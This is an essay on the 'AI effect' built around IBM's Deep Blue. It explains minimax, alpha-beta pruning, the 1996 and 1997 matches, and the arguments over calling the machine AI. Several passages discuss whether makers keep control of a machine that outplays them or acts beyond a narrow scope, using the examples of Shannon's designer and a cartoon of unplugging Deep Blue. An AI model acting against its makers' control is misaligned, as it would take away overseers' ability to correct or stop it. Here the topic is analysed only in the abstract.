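# Deep Blue, Watson and the redescription of AI achievements as mere computation

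## What the AI effect is and where the idea came from

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task or method as intelligent once a machine succeeds with it. A small example comes from IBM's 1997 website for Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May of that year. The computer scientist Richard Korf reported in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997) that the site's frequently asked questions included whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence, and that IBM's answer was no.

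People who react this way usually accept the result but redescribe it in terms of the machine's mechanism (search, arithmetic, lookup), so that it no longer counts as intelligence. Commentators did this with Deep Blue and again with Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Such descriptions can be perfectly accurate, since Deep Blue did search. The dispute is over how much follows from them, and in particular whether the habit of redescription encouraged a belief, common before 2015, that successful AI would stay narrow and under its makers' control.

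### The wording

The complaint is much older than Deep Blue. *Quote* (O'Toole, 2024), a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, lists its many versions by date. The earliest is from 1971, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie credited a colleague, Bertram Raphael, with the remark that AI is a collective name for the problems nobody yet knows how to "solve properly by computer". In 1979 Pamela McCorduck wrote in her history *Machines Who Think* that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". The same year, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Anonymous variants followed in the 1980s, including "If it's useful, it isn't AI" and "If you can understand how it works,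 it isn't AI". In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in *Wired* magazine that people call each piece of the problem "just a computation" as soon as researchers have figured it out.

Many readers will know the idea from another line, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", which writers usually credit to John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field. There is no early source for the line, and the earliest attribution to McCarthy that O'Toole found dates from October 2011, after his death. Three well-known books on AI, by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman, repeat the attribution, all relying on the same 2012 article.

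These sayings are about different things. Raphael's and Tesler's are about the name of a research field. O'Toole notes that early AI researchers wanted programs that could factor polynomials and do calculus, and that when they succeeded, the subject moved out of AI and into the study of algorithms. That could happen without anyone thinking less of the programs. McCorduck's critics, by contrast, were judging the machine itself. Brooks's remark adds a cause, that people stop giving the machine credit once its workings are no longer a mystery.

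Alan Turing described a cause of the AI effect in a 1948 report. The report also contained a chess-playing experiment, which *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* treats as the first version of his test. Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them has found out its rules. On this account, the AI effect can occur without bad faith or wounded pride, and an engineer would be more prone to it than a spectator.

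*The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) argues instead that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness and so find it hard to imagine one without the other. When they meet a machine that behaves intelligently but that they are sure is not aware of anything, they resolve the conflict by denying that it is intelligent. Krašovec calls this step a non sequitur, which seems right, because a lack of awareness does not by itself show a lack of intelligence. Krašovec's case is theoretical, and it would take experiments to show whether people really reason this way. The paper also makes a redescription of the kind it criticises. It defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous and effective decisions in response to an environment, and on that basis dismisses early AI as unintelligent because it only applied preset rules.

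### The ELIZA effect

People also make the opposite mistake and see understanding in simple programs, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, released ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. If a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA asked whether he had. Users began to credit the program with understanding and concern, some while knowing quite well how limited it was. Weizenbaum later wrote that he had not realised so simple a program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Hofstadter's example of the effect is a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude.

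The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to credit a program with understanding it doesn't have. Telling an ELIZA user that the program rearranges sentences corrects that error. McCorduck found the same kind of statement irritating when critics made it about checkers programs.

Krašovec places the ELIZA effect and the AI effect at opposite ends of one scale, since in both cases people measure machines against human intelligence, and suggests that weak programs bring out the ELIZA effect and strong ones the AI effect. The dates O'Toole collected fit this poorly, because most of the sayings come from between 1971 and 1988, when AI was not yet intelligent at all by Krašovec's own standard. It is more likely that the two errors have always existed side by side, in different people or even in the same person at different times.

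### Why chess became the test

Chess mattered more in these arguments than any other task. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave the technical reasons for choosing it in the first paper on the subject, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The moves and the goal are exactly defined, the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and its separate squares and pieces suit a digital machine. Skilled play was also generally thought to require thinking, so Shannon argued that a program that played well would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanized or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". He thus anticipated the AI effect 47 years before Kasparov lost, and he presented restricting the concept as a reasonable option.

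Other games would have met the formal requirements, but researchers chose chess because of the culture around it, according to Ensmenger (2011) in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* Europeans had long regarded chess as the summit of intellect. Players had also recorded their games for generations in a notation that computers could easily use, and had built up a large literature on how to judge a position. The title's comparison comes from the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on chess in 1965. He replied that chess was the drosophila of AI, meaning that it would serve the field as the fruit fly had served genetics. In 1973 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made a stronger claim, writing with William Chase that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core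 of human intellectual endeavor".

On November 14, 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Allen Newell had prepared the lecture together, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). One of its four predictions, recorded in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, was that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade unless the rules barred it. They expected machines to do much more than play chess. In a passage in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they look forward to a "visible future" in which machines could handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

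The ten years ran out in 1967, three decades before Deep Blue's victory. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. Researchers had repeated the ten-year claim almost continuously since about 1960, and Korf counted the failure to deliver among the reasons the term AI had become tainted by the 1990s.

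### Imitating players or searching

Simon's prediction left open how the machine would play, and researchers disagreed about this early on. Perfect play was impractical under any approach. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for one move and its reply, and about 10^120 possible 40-move games. A machine that checked one game every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

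A program therefore has to stop searching at some point and estimate. Shannon proposed an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without searching further. His example gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, took off half a point for each badly placed pawn, added a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and subtracted the opponent's total, calculated the same way. The program then follows a rule called minimax, which assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best answers to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1.

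In what Shannon called a type A strategy, the program applies minimax to every possible line down to a fixed depth. He estimated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move even at a very optimistic computer speed, and that the program would still play weakly. Strong human players examine far fewer positions. The Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot had asked masters to think aloud over a position, and in one typical case the master considered 44 positions in all. Shannon's type B strategy borrowed something from the human approach, following checks, captures and other forcing moves a long way and dropping unpromising lines early.

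Shannon's closing pages are more mixed than Ensmenger's account, which treats type B as the imitative approach and as Shannon's clear favourite. Shannon wrote that even the improved strategy gave an impression of relying too much on "brute force", and he sketched a further program that would recognise familiar types of position as a master does. But he denied that anyone should design the strategy "in our own image". Computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognition, so he thought they should calculate more than people do.

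For a while researchers tried both approaches. Alex Bernstein at IBM wrote a selective program in the late 1950s, while Newell, Simon and their colleague Clifford Shaw combined minimax with alpha-beta pruning, a way of skipping branches that cannot change the final choice. Minimax had the practical advantage that the same program played better on any faster computer. After a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won the main American computer chess championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach. As a result, Ensmenger writes, "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared".

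In chess, part of the denial of intelligence came long before the machine's success, although Krašovec says that it always comes after. Shannon was already uneasy about brute force in 1950, when no chess program had yet run on any computer, so the people who used the phrase in 1997 had not invented it as an excuse. After the machine's success, people did demote chess itself, from the core of human intellectual endeavour to a game that a fast enough calculator can win.

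### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a machine is "only computing" may mean any of four things.

The method claim is that the machine does the task differently from a person. This is true of chess. De Groot's master looked at 44 positions before choosing a move, while Deep Blue examined about 200 million every second, according to Korf. Korf interpreted IBM's "no" as based on this claim.

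The understanding claim is that the machine grasps no meaning and has no experience. The critics McCorduck described were making a similar claim. The number of positions a machine examines cannot settle whether it understands chess, since it might understand the game in a way alien to us, or might copy a master's procedure step by step without understanding anything.

The scope claim is that the machine can do only one kind of task. This was true of the chess programs, which was disappointing because Shannon had wanted chess to act as a "wedge" to open up other problems, such as translation, logical deduction and the routing of telephone calls. Unlike the understanding claim, the scope claim is easy to test, and it can be true of one machine but false of its successor.

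The control claim is that the machine does only what its makers intend and poses no danger of its own. People often take "only computing" to imply this, even when the speaker has argued only about the machine's method, understanding or scope.

A pocket calculator shows why the claim that a machine is harmless needs its own argument. To multiply 47 by 86, it shifts and adds binary digits, where a person would recall that seven sixes are 42 and carry the four. It has no understanding of what the resulting 4,042 might count, and it can only do arithmetic. The claims about method, understanding and scope are all true of the calculator, but it is harmless for other reasons: it acts only on its own display, it stops after each calculation, and the person holding it decides what to do with the answer.

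Suppose an engineer connects the same chip to a pump that delivers a drug to a patient, and a mistake in the program misplaces the decimal point for certain body weights. The chip still works unlike a person, understands nothing and does only sums, but it now does something its makers never intended, and the patient may die. To defend the control claim, one would have to look at what the output is connected to, how well the makers can foresee it, and whether anybody can step in before it does harm, none of which can be learned from the description "only arithmetic".

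A misplaced decimal point is just a fault, but a danger of the machine's own suggests something more, such as a machine that outplays the people who built it. Shannon considered a mild case of this in a popular article, *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950). He wrote that the machine might well defeat its own designer, who would need several weeks to work out by hand a move that the machine finds in a few minutes. Knowing every rule in the program would not help the designer predict the next move in time. He would still have control, because if "sufficiently nettled" he could change the program so that it searched less deeply. This is a real argument for the control claim, but it depends on the designer having access to the program and on nothing stopping the change. Whether the machine could think would make no difference to the argument's strength.

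## How Deep Blue chose its moves, and whether "brute force" describes it

Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with hundreds of chips that could only play chess. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), the chips' designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, traced every modern chess machine to Shannon's outline of a minimax search with an evaluation function. Programmers had added a good deal to this outline by 1997, and whether "brute force" fairly describes the result depends mostly on what they added.

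### Minimax and alpha-beta on a small tree

In a simple example, White has two moves, A and B, Black has two replies to each, and White has two follow-ups to each reply. The search is three plies deep (a ply is a move by one player) and reaches eight final positions, which the evaluation function scores from White's side. The scores below come from an illustration in Marsland's *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (1986).

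| White's move | Black's reply | Scores of White's two follow-ups | White's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 5, 4 | 5 |
| A | A2 | 6, 1 | 6 |
| B | B1 | 9, 7 | 9 |
| B | B2 | 3, 2 | 3 |

Minimax works back from the end. If Black answers A with A1, White will take the 5 rather than the 4, and after A2 White will take the 6. Black wants a low score, so it picks A1, which makes A worth 5. Likewise, B is worth 3, because Black will answer it with B2. White therefore plays A. The 9 is the highest score in the table but doesn't affect the choice, since Black would never allow it.

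Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer without scoring every position. Suppose the program has found that Black can hold White to 5 by playing A1. It then examines A2, where the first follow-up scores 6. White can now get at least 6 after A2, so Black will prefer A1 whatever the other follow-up is worth, and the program can skip it. The method is named after two limits, alpha and beta, which are updated during the search and record the score each side is already sure of getting.

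In this order the program scores seven positions instead of eight. If it looks at B2 before B1, it finds that White's best score there is 3, so Black can hold B to 3 at most. A already guarantees White 5, so the program can drop B without looking at B1, and the total falls to five. How much alpha-beta saves therefore depends on trying good moves first, and with the worst possible ordering it saves nothing.

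Hsu explains that a bad move needs only one refutation. If a move leaves the queen unprotected, a player who finds one reply that wins the queen can reject the move without studying the other replies. Hsu adds that human players have long reasoned this way implicitly. Shannon's type B search, by contrast, may drop a good move because it looks poor, and Marsland considered that kind of pruning error-prone and dangerous.

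### The same calculation for chess

Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved how small an alpha-beta search can get. If every position has W moves and the search goes D plies deep, a perfectly ordered search still has to score this many final positions:

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

The brackets mean that D/2 is rounded up in one case and down in the other. In the small tree W is 2 and D is 3, which gives 4 + 2 − 1 = 5.

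A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, by Marsland's figure. A search 12 plies deep, or six moves by each player, therefore has 35^12 lines, roughly 3.4 × 10^18. Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. At that speed, plain minimax would have needed about 850 years to choose one move. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta pruning reduces the search to 2 × 35^6 − 1 positions, about 3.7 × 10^9, which would take 29 seconds. That cuts the work by a factor of more than 900 million, a gain no hardware of the time could have matched.

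This calculation simplifies a good deal. The number of legal moves varies from one position to the next, and the depth of a real search varies from line to line. No program orders its moves perfectly, since a program that knew the best move in advance would have no need to search. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, and a program that stores its results can reuse them. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) found that this reuse cut the smallest possible nine-ply chess search to about a quarter of its size. It also collected reports in which real chess programs searched 1.2 to 2.2 times as many positions as the ideal alpha-beta tree contains.

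For a 12-ply search at 1.2 to 2.2 times the ideal, multiplied by two to four for a routine called quiescence search (explained below), the estimate is 9 to 32 billion positions. At its average speed, Deep Blue searched about 23 billion in three minutes, its normal time for a move. The agreement is partly luck, because reused results lower the true number and other parts of the search raise it, but the formula gives the right order of magnitude.

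### The 1997 machine

Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu, the core of the IBM team, described the finished machine in their 2002 paper *Deep Blue*. The machine had 30 computers, or nodes, and 480 chess chips. IBM advertised a speed of 200 million positions a second, which most accounts repeat, but the paper gives an average of 126 million for longer searches. In three minutes the machine could search to a full-width depth of about 12.2 plies, meaning that it considered every legal move to that depth except those that alpha-beta had made irrelevant.

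The nodes and chips divided the work by depth. In a 12-ply search, as Hsu describes it, one node searched the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 nodes then searched four plies further, which produced about a million, and the chips searched the last four. Each chip handled 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position.

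The software on the nodes examined less than one per cent of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the search depth, and it provided most of the machine's selectivity. It searched lines of forcing moves, which leave the opponent few sensible replies, much deeper than other lines, to about 40 plies.

The team had learned the value of selective search from earlier machines. One of Deep Blue's ancestors, ChipTest, won the 1987 North American computer championship. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) reported evidence that the major factor in its success was a new way of extending the search, called singular extensions, rather than the speed that people often credited. The technique looks further ahead wherever one move turns out to be much better than all the alternatives. It needs no knowledge of chess, because the search itself reveals which moves stand out. In *Deep Blue System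 Overview*, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) reported that they were using a revised version. Their experience with another predecessor had taught them that "the deeper the searcher, the more selective the search should be".

Each line ended with a quiescence search on the chips. If a search stopped just after White had captured Black's queen, White would appear to be a queen ahead, even if Black could take White's queen on the next move. Quiescence search therefore plays out the captures, and in Deep Blue some of the checks as well, until the position settles. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one that searched four plies deeper without it. Searching four more plies can multiply the work by a thousand, whereas quiescence search usually multiplies it by two to four.

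### The 1996 defeat and the work on evaluation

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first that a world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. After four games the score was level, but Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses. He won the last two games and the match, 4–2. Hsu concluded that speed alone had not been enough.

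Campbell, Hoane and Hsu judged the search adequate and spent most of their time before the rematch on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. A feature is a pattern the machine can recognise on the board, such as a pinned piece or a gap in the pawns around the king, and each feature has a weight that determines how much it counts. Hsu wrote that more software work could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team chose to work on chess knowledge instead.

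Some of this knowledge was intricate. Before a king had castled (moved to shelter near a corner), the chip estimated how safe it would be on the king's side, on the queen's side and in the centre. Each estimate took account of the attacking pieces, the soundness of the pawn shelter and the control of nearby squares. The chip then combined the three estimates, with weights that depended on how easy it was to castle and which place was safest. Shannon's sample formula had no term for king safety, though he listed an exposed king among the weaknesses a program should consider.

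Much of the new knowledge came from the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who joined the team full-time in August 1996. According to *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), an article in the New York Times, Benjamin played position after position against the machine and filled notebooks with its mistakes, which Hoane then wrote code to correct. Rooks, for example, are strongest on an open file, a column with no pawns on it. Deep Blue, however, opened a file for its rook too early whenever it could do so by exchanging pawns. Benjamin fixed this by giving the rook credit for standing on the file before it was open, so that the machine gained nothing by opening it early.

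The team also tried an approach closer to how a master recognises a familiar position. They adapted Flash, a program that detected similarities in genetic patterns, hoping Deep Blue could use it to find past grandmaster games that resembled the one in progress and borrow from them. It failed because chess was, as Hoane put it, "just too chaotic". A difference on a single square can completely change a position, and nobody could define what made two positions similar.

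People did not set every weight by hand. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, reported that Gerald Tesauro used neural networks to help tune the evaluation function. Tesauro was an IBM researcher whose backgammon program had taught itself to play at the level of the best humans. He did this tuning before the match, but the team changed Deep Blue's weights between games in 1997.

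Deep Blue relied on a book of prepared positions for its opening moves. Three more grandmasters, Miguel Illescas, John Fedorowicz and Nick de Firmian, joined Benjamin for the last two months to work on it. In the second game of the rematch, Deep Blue's first nine moves came from the book. The next eight came automatically from an extension of the book, which summarised what grandmasters had played in the same positions. Deep Blue did not have to search for a move until move 18. These first 17 moves were lookup, although Shannon had already pointed out that masters play their openings from memory too.

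### The rematch

The rematch took place in New York from May 3 to 11, 1997, and Deep Blue won 3½–2½. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second. The next three were draws, and Kasparov lost the sixth in 19 moves after a well-known opening mistake. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess overall but had failed to turn his chances into wins. Six games are too few to show which player was stronger.

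The second game caused the most argument. Deep Blue passed over a queen move that won material and played a quiet bishop move instead, which Kasparov said only the best players in the world could have found. He hinted that a human might have helped. Schaeffer and Plaat's simpler explanation was that Deep Blue had searched for about 15 minutes instead of the usual three, and had found that the queen move would give Kasparov good play in return for the material, while the bishop move kept the gains without that drawback. Kasparov later resigned in a position he could have drawn by perpetual check. Deep Blue had also missed the draw, because it lay slightly too deep for its search.

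So a long search produced a move that looked like positional judgement, but the search relied on the evaluation function to weigh material against position. A faster machine with a cruder evaluation function might well have taken the material.

### How well "brute force" fits

The best evidence for the label "brute force" is a forecast, based on speed alone, that the team made before Deep Blue was finished. In 1995 Hsu, Campbell and Hoane estimated that Kasparov was about 350 rating points stronger than their earlier machine Deep Thought, which he had beaten easily in 1989. They added 200 points because he could study its games. In earlier experiments, each extra ply of search had added about 200 points and required roughly six times the speed. Closing the gap would therefore take three more plies, which meant raising Deep Thought's speed from 700,000 positions a second to at least 150 million.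 Deep Blue ran at close to that speed and played Kasparov about evenly, as the team had forecast.

Simon and Seirawan (1997), however, in *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, credited most of the improvement between the two matches to chess knowledge rather than speed. The machine's speed had only doubled, and they put the effective number of branches at each ply at four or five after pruning. At that rate, doubling the speed adds at most half a ply, worth 100 points or less by the team's own rule. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched noticed a change in the quality of play, especially in how Deep Blue adapted to different kinds of position.

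A hardware fault provided something like a controlled test in early 1997, when the team tried out a single chip running at only 7 to 14 per cent of its proper speed. This made it about as fast as the best commercial chess program on a desktop computer. The chip won all ten games it played against two of the top commercial programs. Since the speeds were similar, the difference must have come from the evaluation function and the way the machine searched. The result is weaker evidence about play against people because, as Hsu noted, the commercial programs had serious positional weaknesses that the chip exploited repeatedly.

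A comparison by Kasparov's team supports both sides. His computer adviser, Frederic Friedel, told the New York Times that Fritz, a commercial program running on hardware a thousand times less powerful, chose the same move as Deep Blue 80 per cent of the time within about a minute. It found most of the others after six to eight hours, so for those moves extra time could make up for slower hardware. It never found perhaps one per cent of the moves, even with hints. Friedel concluded that the secret was the programming. But these percentages are a crude measure, since one exceptional move can decide a game.

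"Brute force" has a technical meaning and a dismissive one. Chess programmers use it for a full-width search, which tries every move (Shannon's type A). Deep Blue's designers used it this way in 1995, when they described a search with "a brute force search depth of 12 plies" that reached about 36 plies at its deepest. The term is accurate for the full-width part of that search. Hsu estimated that in 60 to 90 per cent of the positions at the end of a 12-ply search, one side is more than a pawn away from the expected balance, because the search includes some outrageously bad moves, most of which no human player would waste time on.

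"Brute force" describes Deep Blue less accurately than "a very fast selective search guided by chess knowledge that people had written." Used dismissively, the phrase "brute force" wrongly suggests that Deep Blue won by speed alone. Without pruning, its speed would have been useless, and a fast search with the 1996 evaluation function had already lost.

Even under a better description than "brute force", Deep Blue's method was not human. The philosopher John Searle could accept every detail of this mechanism and still deny that the machine understood chess. Deep Blue also did not learn as it played. Kasparov took four games in 1996 to work out how to beat it, whereas Deep Blue could not correct a weakness until its programmers had found it and changed the weights. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned its evaluation function by playing against itself.

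## IBM's denial that Deep Blue was AI, and the dispute among researchers

IBM was already denying that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence before the machine had won a match. According to Korf, the company's web pages made the claim during both the 1996 and 1997 matches. The wording survives because Willard McCarty, a lecturer at King's College London, copied it to an email discussion group in *Deep Blue and human intelligence* (1997). He did so on the morning of May 10, when the rematch was level with two games to play. Critics usually deny that a machine is intelligent after it has succeeded, but IBM did so in advance, while spending heavily to promote Deep Blue.

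### IBM's answer

IBM denied that Deep Blue was AI, mainly because it took AI to mean imitating human thought. It said that earlier programs had tried to do this and had done it badly, and that nobody understood thinking well enough to copy it. According to IBM, Deep Blue's designers had therefore gone back to computing power, with a simpler search and evaluation function. IBM quoted Murray Campbell as saying that there was "no psychology at work" in the machine, and added that it did not learn about its opponent during play. This account of Deep Blue's method is mostly accurate, although "simpler" is an odd description of an evaluation function with 8,000 features.

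The rest of IBM's answer went well beyond method. IBM wrote that Deep Blue reacted rather than thought, which is an understanding claim. It also called the machine less intelligent than the stupidest person. Since most people would lose to Deep Blue at chess, this makes sense only as a scope claim. IBM then jokingly promised that Deep Blue could never be HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001*, and that it would not occur to the machine to try, which is a version of the control claim. Nearly all of IBM's evidence was about how the machine chose its moves, and the company treated its other claims as obvious.

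IBM also compared Deep Blue to a "turbocharged" expert system, a program that applies knowledge collected from human specialists. Expert systems came out of AI research and were among its best-known products, so IBM was likening Deep Blue to an AI program while denying that it used AI.

### Why a company would turn down the credit

IBM wanted to sell computers. In the same answer, it turns from chess to an airline that has to schedule 570 planes of 25 types to 150 destinations. It adds that much of Deep Blue was standard hardware, which was good news for anyone with "a 7-figure problem on a 6-figure budget". An airline could buy that hardware but had no use for a formula that scored the safety of a king.

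Publicity also mattered. In *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell and Dag Spicer, a curator at the Computer History Museum, discussed the business case for the project, which had run for seven years without leading to direct revenue. But part of the research division's job was to win the company prestige, which it called "luster". Business Standard reported in 1997 that IBM had spent about $5 million on staging the match and gained millions of dollars' worth of free publicity. Korf was not surprised that a company with so much invested in its image would avoid a term with bad associations. IBM referred to those associations in its own answer, which said that AI was more successful in science fiction than on earth.

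Campbell later gave a different reason. Yao (2022), in *IoT World Austin 2022*, reports him as saying that everybody knew *2001* and had some concerns about AI, so the team often used terms such as "data analytics" to "soften it". Campbell was recalling events from 25 years earlier, and the vocabulary sounds more recent than 1997. Still, the joke about HAL shows that people at IBM were thinking about the film at the time. IBM's denial reassured customers who might have worried that AI didn't work, as well as members of the public who might have worried that it would work too well.

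As AI's reputation recovered, Campbell began to use the term. He told New (2016), in *5 Qs for Murray Campbell, Distinguished Research Staff Member at IBM*, that the team had combined "artificial intelligence technologies" with large-scale computing. In Scientific American's 2017 interview *20 Years after Deep Blue*, he described his role on the team as "the AI expert". The term's meaning had shifted somewhat, as Campbell acknowledged in 2022 when he called Deep Blue "an AI system as we now call it", but search had been part of AI research since the 1950s. The change of label probably owes more to the term's usefulness to IBM in each period than to any discovery about Deep Blue.

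### What the builders said

The people who built Deep Blue described it much as the website did, but for them the description was more than marketing. Three weeks after the 1996 match, the journalist John Horgan interviewed the team for Scientific American, with an IBM public relations manager in the room. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, he asked whether the difficulty of beating people at chess suggested that AI had limits. Chung-Jen Tan, the team's manager, replied that the project was not AI. He said researchers had once used chess to demonstrate AI techniques, but around 1980 had found that treating it as a problem of computation gave much better results. "Before you understand the problem, you call it AI," Tan said, and once you understand it, you can reduce it to an algorithm.

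Tan offered Raphael's old complaint about the name of the field as a straightforward definition. If Tan was right, no program that its makers understood could count as AI, however well it performed. Horgan then asked why Kasparov was so hard to beat if chess could be reduced to computation. Campbell answered that people could do some things that the team had not yet managed to reduce to computation, which means that part of chess was still AI by Tan's definition.

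Joe Hoane's denial in 1997, quoted by the columnist Charles Krauthammer in *Be Afraid* (1997), was even broader. Asked how much of his work had gone into artificial intelligence "in emulating human thought", Hoane said none. He said it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way" and that the machine played "through sheer speed of calculation". In the question, AI meant emulating human thought, so he could fairly answer no. But "sheer speed" poorly describes his own work, because he had spent much of the previous year writing code to correct the mistakes that Joel Benjamin found.

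Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chip designer, never set out to build an intelligent machine. *A Match for All Seasons* (Chabris, 2002), a review of Hsu's memoir *Behind Deep Blue*, describes him as sceptical from the start that chess would lead to the core of human intellect. He wondered whether a faster machine might win without getting to the core of anything. The memoir presents the match as a contest between two kinds of people, which Spicer, interviewing Hsu for *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), called "man as performer versus man as toolmaker". Hsu confirmed in the interview that IBM had taken care not to call the machine AI, and said the team had also stressed this, "because that wasn't the intent".

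In the same interview, Hsu was less dismissive about the work itself. He said the team had at first cared only about speed, but had learned in trying to beat Kasparov that "you really need to put the intelligence in", by which he meant chess knowledge. He was willing to call the result intelligent within a very limited domain. To illustrate the limit, he said that if disaster struck the building where they were playing, Kasparov and the team would run while Deep Blue went on computing.

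Campbell also argued that Deep Blue's abilities were too narrow to count as intelligence. He told Spicer that if someone slightly changed the way a pawn moves, a grandmaster would adapt, but Deep Blue would stop working until its makers reprogrammed it, and it might need new hardware. This argument is better than the website's because it includes a test that the machine would fail. Campbell's favourite cartoon showed Deep Blue thinking about chess moves while Kasparov thought about unplugging it. Campbell thought it showed why only Kasparov was intelligent, since only he could consider actions outside the game.

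The cartoon also shows how a scope claim can support a control claim. A machine that deals only with chess positions cannot notice a hand reaching for its plug, so people can always switch it off. This was a good reason not to worry about Deep Blue, but it would not apply to a machine with a wider range, even one that also worked by "sheer speed of calculation".

### Korf's reply

Richard Korf answered IBM in a two-page paper for a workshop on the matches at AAAI-97, the 1997 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He wrote most of it before the rematch, so he was claiming credit for AI before he knew Deep Blue would win.

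He began by conceding that Deep Blue did not use AI if, as IBM defined it, AI means simulating human intelligence. But AI researchers had always worked on more than that, and many of their techniques were not remotely plausible as accounts of how people think.

Korf also argued from history. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published minimax in 1944, before there was a field of AI. In the 1950s AI researchers added the evaluation function and alpha-beta pruning, and these still formed the core of every chess program, including Deep Blue. Shannon's chess paper was older than the term "artificial intelligence", and the earliest books on AI featured chess and checkers programs prominently. Korf concluded that if any technique deserved to be called AI, this method of search did.

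Korf found IBM's comparison of Deep Blue with expert systems revealing. IBM cited the database of opening moves as evidence, but Korf pointed out that this was a rote table, not a set of rules, and that the machine had to rely on search once the opening was over. He suspected that IBM had chosen the comparison because the public found "expert system" more palatable than "artificial intelligence" and more familiar than "heuristic search".

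Korf then turned from IBM to his own colleagues. Computer vision, speech understanding, robotics, machine learning and several other subjects had begun as parts of AI but now had their own conferences and journals, and many of the people in them no longer thought of themselves as AI researchers. Korf considered this growth a success, but one that harmed the parent field. If every subfield leaves once it starts to work, AI is "left only with its failures", along with new, unproven subfields.

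Korf was concerned about AI's reputation, but no longer counting solved problems as AI would also lower people's expectations of the field. Suppose researchers take on ten problems and solve six of them in thirty years, and each solved problem becomes a subject with its own name. Someone who then looks up AI's achievements will find only the four unsolved problems, even if nobody has said anything false about any single program. That person may well expect the next attempt to fail too, although researchers solved six of the ten.

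Only people who judge by the label would make this mistake. An engineer who had followed speech recognition for twenty years would know how far it had come, whatever its conferences were called. Six successes on separate narrow problems also would not show that a general system was close. Korf described a plausible way for relabelling to lower expectations, but he did not measure whether it had, or how much the departures had hurt AI's image. He blamed part of that damage on the field itself, for repeatedly promising a chess champion within ten years and for lacking scientific rigour.

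Some AI researchers were happy to claim Deep Blue for their field, even though its creators, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, had said it was not AI. In July 1997 the three shared the $100,000 Fredkin Prize for the first computer to beat the world champion (Case 2003, *Grand Challenge in Chip Design*). Hsu told Spicer that the audience at the match had booed the team after one of the games, whereas the AI researchers at the prize ceremony gave them a standing ovation.

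### Speed or knowledge

Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata also objected to IBM's account in their half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), a two-part article in Communications of the ACM. They wrote that IBM avoided speaking of AI and talked almost exclusively about its parallel computer, but they credited most of Deep Blue's improvement between the matches to chess knowledge. The machine could recognise the type of position and adjust its weights to suit, so a bishop might be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. They pointed out that human players have the same kinds of knowledge.

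This disagreement had practical consequences. If speed had won the match, a company with a hard problem should buy a faster computer, as IBM was suggesting, but if knowledge had won it, the difficulty was getting enough knowledge into the machine. Simon and Munakata thought human programmers could not keep doing this by hand, and they wanted researchers to give high priority to systems that learned patterns for themselves, from published games or from their own analysis. They placed grandmaster chess only near the top of the middle level on a three-level scale of difficulty, and said computers were still far behind people in complex everyday surroundings.

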